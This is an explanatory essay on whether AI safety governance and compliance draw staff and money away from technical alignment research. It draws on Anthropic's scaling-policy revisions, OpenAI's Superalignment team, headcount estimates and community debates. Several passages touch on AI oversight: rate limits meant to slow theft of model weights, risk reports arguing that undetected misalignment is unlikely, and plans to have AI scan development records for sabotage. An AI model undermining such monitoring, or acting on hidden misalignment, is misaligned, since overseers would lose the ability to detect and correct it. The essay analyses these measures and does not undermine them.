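The ASL-3 standard also required better security, and here Karnofsky thinks the results were mixed. Anthropic hired more security staff and concentrated on a few measures against the theft of model weights, above all limits on how fast data can leave its systems. If a model's weights take up one terabyte, a thief with a connection of 10 gigabits per second could copy them in about 13 minutes. At 10 megabytes per second the same theft would take almost 28 hours, which gives defenders time to notice. (The file size and speeds are illustrative.)

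Karnofsky considers these limits a reasonable bet, but he worries that the emphasis on weights led Anthropic to neglect the "unsexy" side of security, the many small improvements that protect against all sorts of attack. He takes some responsibility because he had argued for protecting weights. Staff also disagreed about what the standard required. Some thought it had to stop even a sophisticated employee with authorised access, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude sophisticated insiders from the standard.

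Later events fit his worry about small improvements. In November 2026 Anthropic said it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems (Mathur 2026, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety*). But AI tools that did not exist in 2025 have made such flaws much easier to find, and the company said the number was typical of the industry. Additional ordinary security work in 2025 would have removed some of the flaws, but probably not most.

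The case is evidence that safety frameworks can misdirect effort. It is weaker evidence that they reduce technical safety research, because the people who limit network traffic are mostly security engineers. If the RSP had required something else, those engineers would have done other security work.

### Targets beyond reach

Karnofsky was most concerned about the next safeguards. Anthropic's leadership thought it reasonably likely that models would cross the next thresholds within two years. Staff generally understood the policy to require that, by then, the company could protect its model weights against state-backed hackers. The US research organisation RAND has described security against the most capable of these attackers as "currently not possible". Karnofsky saw no plausible way to meet the requirement in time except by pausing development or slowing it drastically, perhaps for years,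 and he thought that was a bad idea for one company acting alone.

The urgency that had helped with ASL-3 disappeared. Staff could either try ambitious projects that would probably waste resources or improve security gradually and hope the requirement never applied. Karnofsky concludes that a target motivates people only if it is ambitious and achievable, as a runner does better aiming for a personal best than for a world record.

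The policy also put pressure on risk assessment, because Anthropic would have had to slow down or stop if its evaluators had declared that a model crossed one of the higher thresholds. Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to conclude that models were less capable, or safeguards closer to ready, than they were. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable decision as a result.

Weak evaluation methods made this worse. Anthropic activated ASL-3 because it could no longer show that the risk from biological weapons was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic had a similar problem assessing automated research. In February 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate a junior researcher's work, but said that ruling this out was becoming hard and required more subjective judgement than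 it would like.

When deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold depends on judgement, experts can spend weeks arguing about it, under pressure from a company with a large stake in the outcome. A test with a clear answer leaves little room for that pressure. Some of the hours spent complying with a safety framework are therefore a consequence of missing research, and better capability evaluations would make compliance faster and more accurate.

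### What replaced the old policy

Version 3.0 separated what Anthropic would do on its own from what it thought the whole industry should do. It promised to keep its ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors did. Protection against state-backed theft became a recommendation for the industry, and the commitment to pause disappeared. The company added three main things:

- A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic grades its own progress, and the goals are not binding.
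- Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess the overall risk from Anthropic's models, including some that it uses only internally, and explain why it decided to proceed.
- Outside experts must review the reports in certain circumstances.

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July:

| Version | Effective date | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Complete rewrite |
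| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clarified the threshold for automated AI research and that Anthropic may still choose to pause |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Counts the research threshold as met if models could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at competitive cost, or if AI probably doubled the pace of progress |

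This may not have reduced the paperwork. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August, the section on misaligned models alone runs to more than 60 pages, according to the contents list. In it, Anthropic defends eight claims, including that severe, pervasive, undetected misalignment is very unlikely.

No one outside Anthropic knows how long such a report takes to write. As an invented example, if 15 people spent six weeks on each one, two reports a year would take the time of about four full-time employees, and four reports would take about seven and a half. How much of that time is drawn from technical safety research depends on who the 15 people are. Alignment researchers probably do a good part of the work, because a claim about hidden misalignment is hard to defend without them.

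Some of that work is useful to them. Karnofsky helped write an earlier report on the ASL-3 safeguards and found that collecting the information in one place showed the company where its defences were weakest. Later, when colleagues proposed weakening a classifier, others pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. The report changed later decisions, so it was more than symbolic compliance.

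The new goals are also closer to the problem that critics think governance neglects. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic plans, for the threshold on automated research, to assess Claude's behaviour systematically and make meaningful use of interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. It also plans to have AI search records of all critical development work for signs of sabotage. The first plan requires alignment research, and the second is at least closely related to it. Anthropic might have done both anyway, since it had studied interpretability for years before the rewrite.

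These plans may already apply. Playtech.ro's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* (2026) relays a report by the news site Gizmodo on Anthropic's filings before its stock market listing. On 2 November the company wrote that it might be approaching the threshold for a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, and on 10 November it wrote that readers should treat the threshold as met. If this second-hand account is correct, Anthropic had to carry out the most demanding parts of its plan less than nine months after adopting it.

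### A broken promise and an interested witness

Many critics cared less about staff time than about the promise to pause. The LessWrong commenter says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company and that he should hold it to the thresholds, so dropping the commitment looked to him like breaking a promise. Karnofsky replies that the policy always allowed revisions, but accepts that people could easily get the impression that the commitment was binding and that Anthropic was responsible for this.

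Critics can also use his argument about unreachable targets to defend the old policy. The commenter had said for years that no company could resist state-backed hackers in the time available, and Anthropic employees had dismissed him. If a company discovers that it cannot make a model safe enough, a policy that then requires a pause is arguably working as intended. On this view, the old policy became inconvenient when it would have restricted the business, rather than failing because it wasted staff time.

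Karnofsky has an interest in how people see the change. He helped invent these policies, led the rewrite and works for Anthropic, which the old commitment could have forced to stop. He is also married to its president, Daniela Amodei. It suits the company better to say that strict rules hurt safety work than to say that they hurt its revenue. But the parts of his account that go against this interest deserve more weight than his general judgement that the new policy is better. They include his admissions that the classifiers may not have been the best use of researchers' time and that companies cannot manage the risks without regulation.

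Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to view it more favourably. They saw three options for Anthropic. It could keep its commitment and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could use the escape clause, which would reward it for arguing that its models added little risk. Or it could openly drop the commitment and add other measures, the option they preferred. They had already thought a pause unlikely. Still, they expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the new reports.

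Their main criticism of the new system is that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has conceded part of this. In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Ball (2026) quotes him as writing that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" from reports that run to hundreds of pages.

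Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could commit to minimum staffing or investment for the goals in its roadmap. Outsiders could then check whether researchers stayed on research when a report was due. Anthropic has published no such commitment.

They also wanted Anthropic to help create organisations that could review its reports. It has since given six outside researchers the same access to its internal systems as employees. With the consulting firm Accenture, it also plans to put at least $2 billion over five years into independent assessment, according to The Korea Times' *Will Anthropic's IPO lead to better AI regulation?* (2026). That is at least $400 million a year, roughly ten times the whole first round of Britain's Alignment Project. Such a sum could pay for better evaluation methods, or it could attract researchers into auditing with higher salaries. (People in the field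 already disagree about how much of its talent evaluation groups such as METR have absorbed.)

### Commercial priorities and OpenAI's Superalignment team

Like compliance work, products and more capable models compete with safety research inside a company. They need people and computers, and they bring in money. OpenAI's Superalignment team is the best-known case in which researchers said they lost out to these priorities.

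OpenAI announced the team on 5 July 2023. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, an alignment researcher. They gave themselves four years to solve the main technical problems of aligning AI systems much smarter than people. Over the same four years, OpenAI pledged to dedicate 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by the time of the announcement.

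OpenAI's pledge applied to the computing power it had secured by July 2023, so the team's share of the company's total would fall well below 20 percent if the company grew quickly. As a hypothetical example, suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units a year by then, and its total use doubled annually from 100 units in the first year to 800 in the fourth, for a total of 1,500. If the pledge meant 20 units in total, the team would get 1.3 percent of the company's computing power over the four years. If it meant 20 units every year, the team would get 5.3 percent.

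Even so, the team apparently did not receive the computing power OpenAI had promised. In May 2024, about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune anonymously that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more, and that its allocation never came close to 20 percent. OpenAI has not published figures that would settle the matter.

Sutskever and Leike both resigned that month. Leike wrote publicly that his team had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". OpenAI then dissolved the team, just over ten months after announcing it, and moved its remaining members into other research groups. Leike joined Anthropic to lead similar work, so the field lost less research than OpenAI did.

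Paperwork is an unlikely explanation for what happened, because writing a safety framework uses almost no computing power. OpenAI was writing its own framework at the time and published a first version in December 2023. Leike listed preparedness, OpenAI's name for its framework work, with security and alignment among the subjects that deserved more of the company's attention. He thought products were taking priority over all of them, and he did not complain about compliance.

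However, the two companies' experiences concern different resources. Computing power limits large experiments, which compete for it mainly with the training and sale of other models. Interpreting those experiments is limited by experts' time, which risk reports also take up. Commercial priorities could therefore explain OpenAI's shortage of computing power even if Karnofsky was right about the time of Anthropic's staff. The computing shortage was probably more damaging, since the Superalignment team lost most of a promised budget and then ceased to exist, whereas Karnofsky describes people who stayed in safety work but sometimes did the wrong part of it.

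In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei wrote that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, and that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. METR later examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). At that pace, researchers would have about half as much time to study each advance, even if risk reports got no longer.

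### Where Anthropic found more safety staff

In November 2026 Anthropic acted on Amodei's argument by pausing the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It also postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if safety work had not progressed enough.

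Anthropic also moved staff. Fortune (2026) reported in September that about 150 product engineers had moved to security work since April. Mathur writes that by the end of November the company had also moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from the teams that train models and run them for customers. More than 100 others, including senior technical leaders, were to follow. If these groups do not overlap, the moves involve more than 250 people, many times the four to seven and a half jobs that risk reports might take under the invented figures above.

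This is good evidence that commercial work had been occupying far more of the people who could do safety work than compliance had. If the company could move 250 people when its chief executive decided to, reports were not the main reason it was short of safety staff. The move is also some evidence that political pressure and public commitments can add to safety work, though Amodei's own convictions may have mattered more than either.

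Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that the company sometimes makes a real sacrifice to do the right thing, sometimes does not, and at other times is left no choice by events. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit on AI standards, told Fortune in September that the industry needed predictable slowdowns that outsiders could verify, instead of ad hoc decisions by each company.

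A transfer of 250 people also does not add 250 safety researchers. Anthropic has not said how many joined alignment teams, and at least 150 of them, the product engineers, went to security. An engineer who has spent years making models cheaper to run may need months to become useful in alignment research, and the experienced researchers who train her will have less time for their own experiments.

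## 2022 to 2026: where the field's people, money and papers went

Anthropic could move 250 people towards safety work because they already worked for it. Across the field, graduates, employers and funders decide separately whether to put their time or money into research or governance, and nobody keeps an official record. Stephen McAleese made the best-known estimates of the field's size, in 2022 and again in 2025. By his figures, governance grew much faster than technical research, but technical research still doubled.

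### Headcounts in 2022 and 2025

McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) gives rounded totals for both years in full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two people who each spend half their time on AI safety count as one. His non-technical group covers governance, policy, forecasting and advocacy.

| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical FTEs | about 300 | about 600 |
| Non-technical FTEs | about 100 | about 500 |
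| Technical share | 75 percent | 55 percent |

If technical researchers had kept their 2022 share of the field, there would have been about 825 of them among the 1,100 people in 2025, or 225 more than there were. The fall in their share does not show that governance caused this shortfall.

McAleese made the 2025 estimate by listing organisations and checking their staff pages, LinkedIn and published work. He then chose a number for each, which he calls an "intuitive guess". A reader noticed that the technical list included Apart Research twice, with 10 and 40 people, and it now appears once, with 30. The corrected technical list totals 604 FTEs at 67 active organisations, and the non-technical list totals 489 at 45.

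The 2022 and 2025 counts are not strictly comparable. In 2022 McAleese set out to count researchers, including people who study governance. The 2025 list also includes 50 people at the European AI Office, a regulator, and campaigners, such as 20 people at Pause AI. He also found organisations in 2025 that he had missed in 2022.

A fairer comparison uses the 2025 lists for both years. Using their founding dates to remove organisations that did not exist in 2022, and restoring three technical groups that closed in 2024, gives 386 technical and 294 non-technical FTEs for 2022, a technical share of 57 percent. That share falls by only about two percentage points by 2025, instead of 20. The calculation assumes that every organisation was as large in 2022 as in 2025, which is also how McAleese now models growth. If governance groups grew faster than technical ones, the real fall was larger than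 two points. Even so, a good part of the apparent shift probably comes from the longer list.

Both lists miss people. McAleese lists 40 technical FTEs at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. One commenter thought DeepMind's safety team alone had more than 40 people. McAleese told another commenter that he counts teams working full-time on safety, and that he may be missing many company staff who work on it part of the time.

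Safety researchers at universities are also hard to count. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum question *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, McAleese suspected that academic safety work had grown faster than the new organisations he tracks. He lists 10 people at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, but a member put the number at about 18. His figure of 25 for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence may be too high, since someone there thought that perhaps a quarter of those people worked on the relevant risks.

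Another reader pointed out that all of McAleese's revisions to earlier years were upward, and suggested that he might still be undercounting technical researchers by 50 to 100 percent, which would put the 2025 figure between about 900 and 1,200. McAleese attributes the revisions partly to a change in his model, which used to assume that organisations started with one person and grew steadily.

Neither list includes the lawyers, compliance staff and consultants who work for AI companies, so the counts are little help in measuring how much compliance work has grown. The latest count appears to be from 2025, so it also leaves out changes in 2026, including Anthropic's transfers.

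### Whether evaluators count as researchers

McAleese's technical list includes 31 people at METR, 19 at Apollo Research and 50 at Britain's AISI, all of whom he puts under evaluations. Moving these 100 people to the other list reverses the balance:

| Classification of the 100 evaluators | Technical | Non-technical | Technical share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All technical | 604 | 489 | 55 percent |
| Half their time on each side | 554 | 539 | 51 percent |
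| All non-technical | 504 | 589 | 46 percent |

Evaluation work can reasonably be classified either way, because designing a test that a model cannot recognise is research, while running an established test on each new release is closer to inspection. The essay *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* names the same three organisations as the most notable evaluators and calls evaluations "a go-to project" for people who want to prevent extinction.

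The middle row is probably closest to the truth, though no evaluator has published how its staff divide their time. The technical share can therefore move by nine points without anyone changing jobs, more than the two-point change in the comparison that uses the same lists for both years.

### Where the new jobs came from

Organisations founded since 2023 account for 243 of the technical FTEs and 195 of the non-technical ones, about 40 percent of each total. One might expect these shares to differ if new governance groups had been taking people who would otherwise have founded research groups. Their similarity doesn't rule this out, because research might have grown even faster without the new governance groups.

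Three government bodies, the European AI Office, AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, account for 85 of the 195 new non-technical jobs. Governments would probably not have spent that money on alignment research if they had decided not to regulate AI. AISI's 50 evaluators make up a fifth of the technical jobs at new organisations. If evaluation counts as research, governance added these jobs to the technical side.

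The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest groups in the field, fits the critics' account better. McAleese lists 10 technical researchers there until 2024, when their work ended, and five people in advocacy from that year. However, a participant in a later discussion says that MIRI had given up on solving the full alignment problem. If so, MIRI changed course because of doubts about research, and compliance had little to do with it.

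In 2022, before most of the growth in governance, McAleese's model predicted 484 technical FTEs for 2025. He found 604, a quarter more, though some of the excess comes from older groups he had overlooked. Still, a count above the forecast would be surprising if governance had been drawing many people away from technical research.

The growth of AI development may draw more effort away from technical safety research than governance does. In McAleese's model, technical safety research grows 21 percent a year, while a commenter estimated 30 to 40 percent for work on making models more capable. Over five years, a field would grow 2.6-fold at 21 percent and 4.5-fold at 35 percent. Companies that train models want the same programming and machine learning skills as safety groups, whereas policy institutes often want different ones.

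### The dispute over 60 percent

In February 2026 Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, gave a much larger estimate of diversion in the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky's account of Anthropic's new safety framework. Habryka had also criticised Anthropic's broken promise there.

Habryka said that around 2023 the AI safety community could either urge governments to slow AI development directly, for instance by limiting the computing power companies used for training, or seek conditional commitments, such as the if-then rules in Anthropic's first policy. He thought most resources went into the second plan. METR and Apollo would develop tests to detect when a model was dangerous, and people inside companies and governments would work out what had to happen next.

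When another commenter objected that this overstated the effort, Habryka estimated it at "around 60%" of talent and funding. He called the plan a huge waste of resources, saying that hardly anyone had adopted such commitments and that the few who had came to regret it.

The objections concerned both the size of the estimate and people's reasons for doing the work. The other commenter pointed to research on reducing misalignment, such as Redwood Research's, and thought METR and Apollo had moved away from the plan at least a year earlier. Karnofsky said interest in evaluations came before the idea of conditional commitments and had always attracted more resources. Evaluations also had uses that did not depend on commitments, and he thought most people in AI safety worked on neither.

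Habryka answered from memory. He had talked with people considering jobs at METR and Apollo and had assessed both organisations for grants. The case for safety frameworks had seemed central in those conversations. He also believed that almost half of the field's safety talent worked at Anthropic and that the RSP had guided most safety work there in 2024 and 2025.

Karnofsky replied that this didn't sound "remotely right". He said the RSP had given a lot of safety work an organising framework, but much of that work would have made sense without it. Habryka conceded that he had overstated the ratios, and suggested that the RSP was responsible for perhaps 15 to 20 percent of the work at Anthropic.

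That concession makes the original 60 percent hard to sustain. If half the field's talent is at Anthropic and the RSP drives 20 percent of the work there, it accounts for 10 percent of the field. Everyone outside Anthropic would have to work on evaluations or commitments to bring the total to 60. (Habryka may have meant to leave the companies out of his estimate, in which case this calculation doesn't apply.)

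McAleese's lists don't support the figure either. METR, Apollo and AISI's evaluators make up 9 percent of his combined total. Adding every non-technical job raises the share to 54 percent, or 58 percent without the AI companies, but those jobs include ones at Pause AI and other groups that campaign for the direct limits Habryka prefers. The true share by headcount must therefore be well below these percentages. But Habryka was talking about talent and funding, and evaluation groups may have attracted an unusually large share of the most sought-after people.

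Habryka's complaint also differs from the crowding-out claim. He wanted people to argue for regulation that slows AI development, and said technical safety work was among the less valuable things an additional person could do. Another participant thought the money spent on evaluations should have gone to raising awareness and lobbying. If they had got their way, much of the effort would have moved from one kind of governance to another, and technical research might have gained very little.

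### Previous jobs and other options

The same discussion produced the most detailed evidence on where evaluators came from. Beth Barnes, who leads METR, had presented evaluations as a promising way to reduce existential risk from AI in her talk *Safety evaluations and standards for AI*. In the discussion, she disputed that METR had used up much of the community's talent. She thought that only two or three of its current employees had held full-time technical safety jobs before joining, and said she tracks this when hiring because she doesn't want to pull people away from other good work.

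Another commenter recognised about half the names on METR's staff list as people who had spent four to eight years around AI safety. The commenter named 14 of them, including Barnes, and thought they would probably be working on a related project if they were not at METR. Lawrence Chan, for example, had worked at Redwood Research, and Thomas Kwa had been a researcher at MIRI.

Barnes went through the names and counted Chan, herself and Daniel Filan as having come to METR from full-time technical safety research, though she did not consider herself or Filan central examples. She was unsure about Kwa. Most of the others had come from degree programmes, grantmaking, policy or other work that she did not put in that category. Nikola Jurkovic, for instance, had joined straight from his undergraduate degree. She added David Rein, whom the other commenter had missed, as the clearest example. Her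 total is therefore four or five, depending on Kwa. She accepted that her first statement had been too strong, but still thought METR had not greatly reduced the supply of technical researchers.

Much of the disagreement arose because Barnes counted people with full-time technical jobs, while her critic counted anyone with a history in the community. Neither count measures how many researchers METR took from other work, because a person's last job is a poor guide to what they would have done without METR's offer. A graduate with no previous job might have joined an alignment team, and an experienced safety researcher might have been about to leave for a company that pays more. Barnes also said that more than one person on the list had few other options at the time, for personal reasons.

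Even rough assumptions about what people would otherwise have done can change the answer a great deal. Suppose METR has 31 employees, as in McAleese's 2025 list, and four of them came from technical safety jobs. If two of those four would have stayed in research, and nine of the other 27 would have entered it, METR drew 11 people from research, or 35 percent of its staff. Counting only the four who came from technical safety jobs gives 13 percent, and counting everyone on the critic's list gives 45 percent. The two and the nine are invented, but any estimate needs assumptions like them.

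If Redwood Research loses a candidate to METR, it can usually offer the job to the next person on its list. Research then loses only the difference between what the two candidates would have contributed, unless suitable people are so scarce that the job stays unfilled. METR could reduce the uncertainty about the size of this loss by asking new employees which other offers they had and what happened to the jobs they turned down.

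Barnes thought Anthropic had taken on far more experienced people than METR. From memory, she named 30 employees there with earlier safety experience, expected to be wrong about roughly two, and thought there were probably another 30 less clear cases. Another commenter agreed that METR had done little harm to the supply of technical talent but called Anthropic's effect massive. Habryka agreed that METR had absorbed fewer people than Anthropic or OpenAI, but believed many had joined those companies to work on commitments that came to nothing.

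Barnes's list also suggests that McAleese's figure of 40 for Anthropic was too low. Many people who move to Anthropic study alignment there, so their leaving other employers is not necessarily a loss to safety research. Whether the field is worse off depends on how they divide their time between that research and products or reports, and nobody has published that breakdown.

### Money

Information about money is worse than information about people. Longterm Wiki's *Safety Research & Resources*, an online reference page with a machine-written summary, puts annual funding for AI safety at $150 million to $400 million but does not divide it between research and governance. It also gives a 1 to 10,000 ratio of safety funding to capabilities funding, which, taken literally, implies an implausible $1.5 trillion to $4 trillion a year for capabilities. Its headcounts match McAleese's, so they do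 not independently confirm his.

One can't infer the funding split from headcounts, because technical research needs expensive computing. If a technical researcher cost $300,000 a year, including computing, and a governance worker cost $150,000, McAleese's 604 technical and 489 governance FTEs would cost about $181 million and $73 million. Technical research would then receive 71 percent of the money with 55 percent of the people. Both per-person costs are invented, but the total of about $255 million falls within the wiki's range.

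Public budgets are also hard to divide between governance and research. AISI's October 2026 allocation mixes research with other work, so whether public spending appears to favour governance or research depends on which category the whole allocation is counted under.

Funding may also be about to grow. A commenter on Karnofsky's post shared a rough estimate by Claude that donations linked to Anthropic's shares could raise yearly spending on AI safety about tenfold. Such an estimate deserves little weight, and the commenter did not know which causes the donors would choose. But if even a small part of that money arrives, funders will have less need to choose between research and policy, and experienced people will become scarcer than money.

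### Papers

Publications provide a longer record. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* covers papers from January 2020 to March 2025 by five AI companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. The researchers used OpenAI's o3-mini model to help decide which papers concerned safety and reliability. They found 1,178 among 9,439 papers on generative AI:

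| Source | Safety and reliability papers | Other generative AI papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five companies | 383 | 2,157 | 15 percent |
| Six universities | 795 | 6,104 | 12 percent |
| Total | 1,178 | 8,261 | 12 percent |

The study labels the second group of figures as all generative AI papers, but the columns add up to 9,439 only if that group excludes the safety papers.

Companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing and evaluation, and gave less attention to problems that arise once people use a model, such as bias. By the end of the period, only universities were still studying ethics and bias. High-stakes matters such as persuasion, misinformation, medicine and finance were the subject of 4 percent of company papers and 6 percent of university papers.

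Alignment was one of the areas on which companies concentrated while they were adopting safety frameworks, which should surprise critics who fear that governance displaces alignment research. The growing attention to testing fits the idea of induced research, since the frameworks committed companies to test their models. But the study doesn't establish why priorities changed, and it offers a commercial explanation, that companies have reasons to avoid publishing research that could make their products look harmful.

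The study also defines alignment broadly enough to include post-training, the later stage in which developers adjust a model's behaviour, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer. This makes a chatbot more pleasant and useful as well as safer. Habryka doesn't count most of this work as AI safety. He says it employs far more people than the rest of the field and has drawn in many former safety researchers. If he is right, commercial work could cause the number of alignment papers to rise while research on verifying a model's goals stands still.

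Universities produced two thirds of the safety papers. Their researchers face the usual grant paperwork but do not write risk reports for frontier models, so AI rules probably take little of their time. If compliance crowds out safety research, it would do so mainly inside the companies. That could still matter, because company research has more influence. In the study, which divides each paper among its authors' institutions, the companies have 1,527 generative AI papers and 119,845 citations, or about 78 per paper. The universities have 3,578 papers and 78,858 citations, or about 22 per paper.

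The paper counts are a weak test of whether compliance draws effort away from technical safety research. They end in March 2025, before the EU's duties for general-purpose models and California's SB 53 took effect, so they can reflect the effects of voluntary frameworks but not of these laws. They also leave out system cards, so they can't distinguish a researcher who spent three months on a system card instead of a paper from one who finished a study that the company chose not to publish.

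## 2023 to 2026: the argument over research and political action

People who worry about catastrophic risks from AI have argued for years, mostly on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, about where the next researcher or grant should go, a question that counts of people and papers cannot settle. Some put technical research first, because no law can make a model safe if nobody knows how. Others put politics first, because they expect research to finish too late or companies to ignore its results. Still others think research and politics are each worth little without the other. Many of the essays are by people who already do the kind of work they recommend, and few contain much data.

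### The case for more technical talent

In 2023 an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that almost nobody was seriously trying to align AI systems more capable than people. Its author estimated that there were about 300 alignment researchers, compared with perhaps 100,000 people doing machine learning research of all kinds. OpenAI had about 400 employees, about seven of them on the team working on this problem.

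Developers at the time aligned models mainly by having people rate the models' answers, which works only while people can judge them. The essay described a future model that proposes a long and complicated business plan, including computer code. If nobody at the company can follow the plan, nobody can tell whether it breaks the law, and the company can't train the model to avoid illegal plans. The author thought researchers could solve this problem because they could now run experiments on real models. He argued that the slow progress so far was only weak evidence that the problem was hard, since the same effort would not have been enough to build GPT-4 either. The essay called for billion-dollar projects staffed by the world's best machine learning researchers.

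The author was enthusiastic about evaluations of dangerous capabilities but classed them as governance, because they gain time without solving the technical problem. Nothing in the essay suggests that governance was keeping alignment research small. Alignment was competing for talent with the rest of the AI industry. By the essay's figures, if 1 percent of machine learning researchers had switched to alignment, the field would have gained 1,000 people, more than three times its existing size. The author also expected public alarm about AI to grow largely by itself, as alarm over Covid had within weeks in early 2020, which would make advocacy less urgent.

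One reader replied that alignment might be impossible, because people's values conflict, and that believing in it was dangerous, because the prospect of a technical solution encourages companies to continue and reassures politicians that clever people are handling the problem. The reader wanted the community to put much more effort into slowing or stopping AI development. Another reader thought the objection set the target too high, since a superintelligent system that followed the wishes of almost any psychologically normal person would still be an acceptable outcome for humanity. The worry about false reassurance doesn't depend on which reader is right, because companies can act on a solution that they merely expect.

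### MIRI's change of strategy

MIRI, which had worked on alignment since about 2003, announced in January 2024 that policy and communications would probably take priority over research (MIRI, 2024). It wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood such systems far better. If governments would not go that far, it wanted them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project later.

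MIRI gave two reasons for the change: it had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, and the public and politicians had been more receptive than it expected. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had called in TIME magazine for a worldwide moratorium, and the response encouraged his colleagues. The heads of three leading AI companies had also signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. MIRI still thought political efforts were very unlikely to succeed, but more likely to than any other plan it knew of. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) described the change as greater hope, "relatively speaking", in agreements between governments.

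MIRI's alignment research shrank before the organisation turned to governance, because its leaders had stopped believing in the research. In December 2020 Nate Soares, one of those leaders, wrote that the research programme MIRI had begun in 2017 had "largely failed". In an update at the end of 2024, MIRI (2024) said it had started to scale back alignment research in late 2020 and 2021 and had turned to communications and governance only in 2023. Its annual spending fell from $7.7 million in 2020 to $5.4 million in 2022, when it had no policy programme to spend the money on.

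The later use of MIRI's money is a better example of diversion. MIRI expected to end 2024 with $16 million in reserve, some of it presumably left from large donations in 2020 and 2021, and to spend $6.5 million to $7 million in 2025. Some of that money came from donors who had supported MIRI when it was known for alignment research, and MIRI did not know how many of its earlier funders would support the new strategy. If some of them would otherwise have paid for research elsewhere, the field lost at most a few million dollars of research. MIRI also continued some alignment research, "though much less than before", according to a member of its communications staff who replied to a post by Roko.

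Lisa Thiergart, a colleague, dissented in a note to the January announcement. She thought MIRI's advantage in the medium to long term was in research, and that it should do more technical work to support regulation, such as studying how safety standards could use measurements properly. She expected solid technical arguments to sway company leaders and government scientists more than public campaigns would. Her view is one version of the complementary position, in which research informs policy.

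A commenter argued that MIRI had given up on research too soon, because perhaps only 10 to 20 people had ever developed original approaches to alignment, and many of them shared the same assumptions. The commenter also argued that a field can seem stuck until someone changes its concepts. Physicists, for example, spent decades looking for the ether, the medium in which they thought light travelled, before Einstein's theory made it unnecessary. The commenter therefore wanted to support more people with ideas of their own and worried about "an increasing push towards policy work". When MIRI posted the announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, another reader predicted that it would achieve little in politics but would discourage people from doing technical research.

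Discouragement of this kind would be hard to detect because it can happen without anyone changing jobs. A student might read that MIRI, an old and respected alignment group, has lost hope, and decide to study something else. But McAleese estimates that the number of technical researchers kept growing, so if MIRI discouraged people, recruitment elsewhere more than made up for it.

### Wentworth on why people leave the hard problems

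In December 2024 John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, offered a different explanation of why so little work addresses the core of alignment. In *The Field of AI Alignment* he argues that most safety researchers choose problems because they are easy, whether or not humanity's survival depends on solving them. He compares the field to a drunk man who lost his keys in a park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see better there.

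He illustrates this with two invented graduates. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report what it knows even when people can't check the answer. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue with each other to help a human judge reach the right conclusion. After a few months, Alice understands why her problem is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance, which applies technical skills to policy questions. Bob has some small results and feels he is making progress, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. If this happens often enough, the people who best understand the hard problems stop working on them.

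Wentworth also describes a faster process, in which a newcomer notices the hard part of a problem, sees no way to begin, and switches to an easier version almost by reflex. The newcomer justifies the switch afterwards, for instance by saying that the easier version will make useful progress or that future AI systems can do the rest.

In this account, researchers turn to governance because technical work is hard, not because policy institutes outbid laboratories for them or take their grants. Alice has stopped making progress before she thinks about policy, and Wentworth says that she might instead burn out or lose her funding. If there were no jobs in AI policy, she might well have joined Bob. Governance would then have reduced the amount of technical research, but not research on the problem that she and the critics care about most.

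Governance work could still do harm if it gave people a respectable reason to give up after six months on a problem that needed six years. But easier research gives them the same reason to leave, and Wentworth thinks it attracts most of the field. He proposes recruiting people with roughly the ability and training of a physicist with a doctorate and letting them form a community mostly separate from the existing one, which would not require governance work to shrink.

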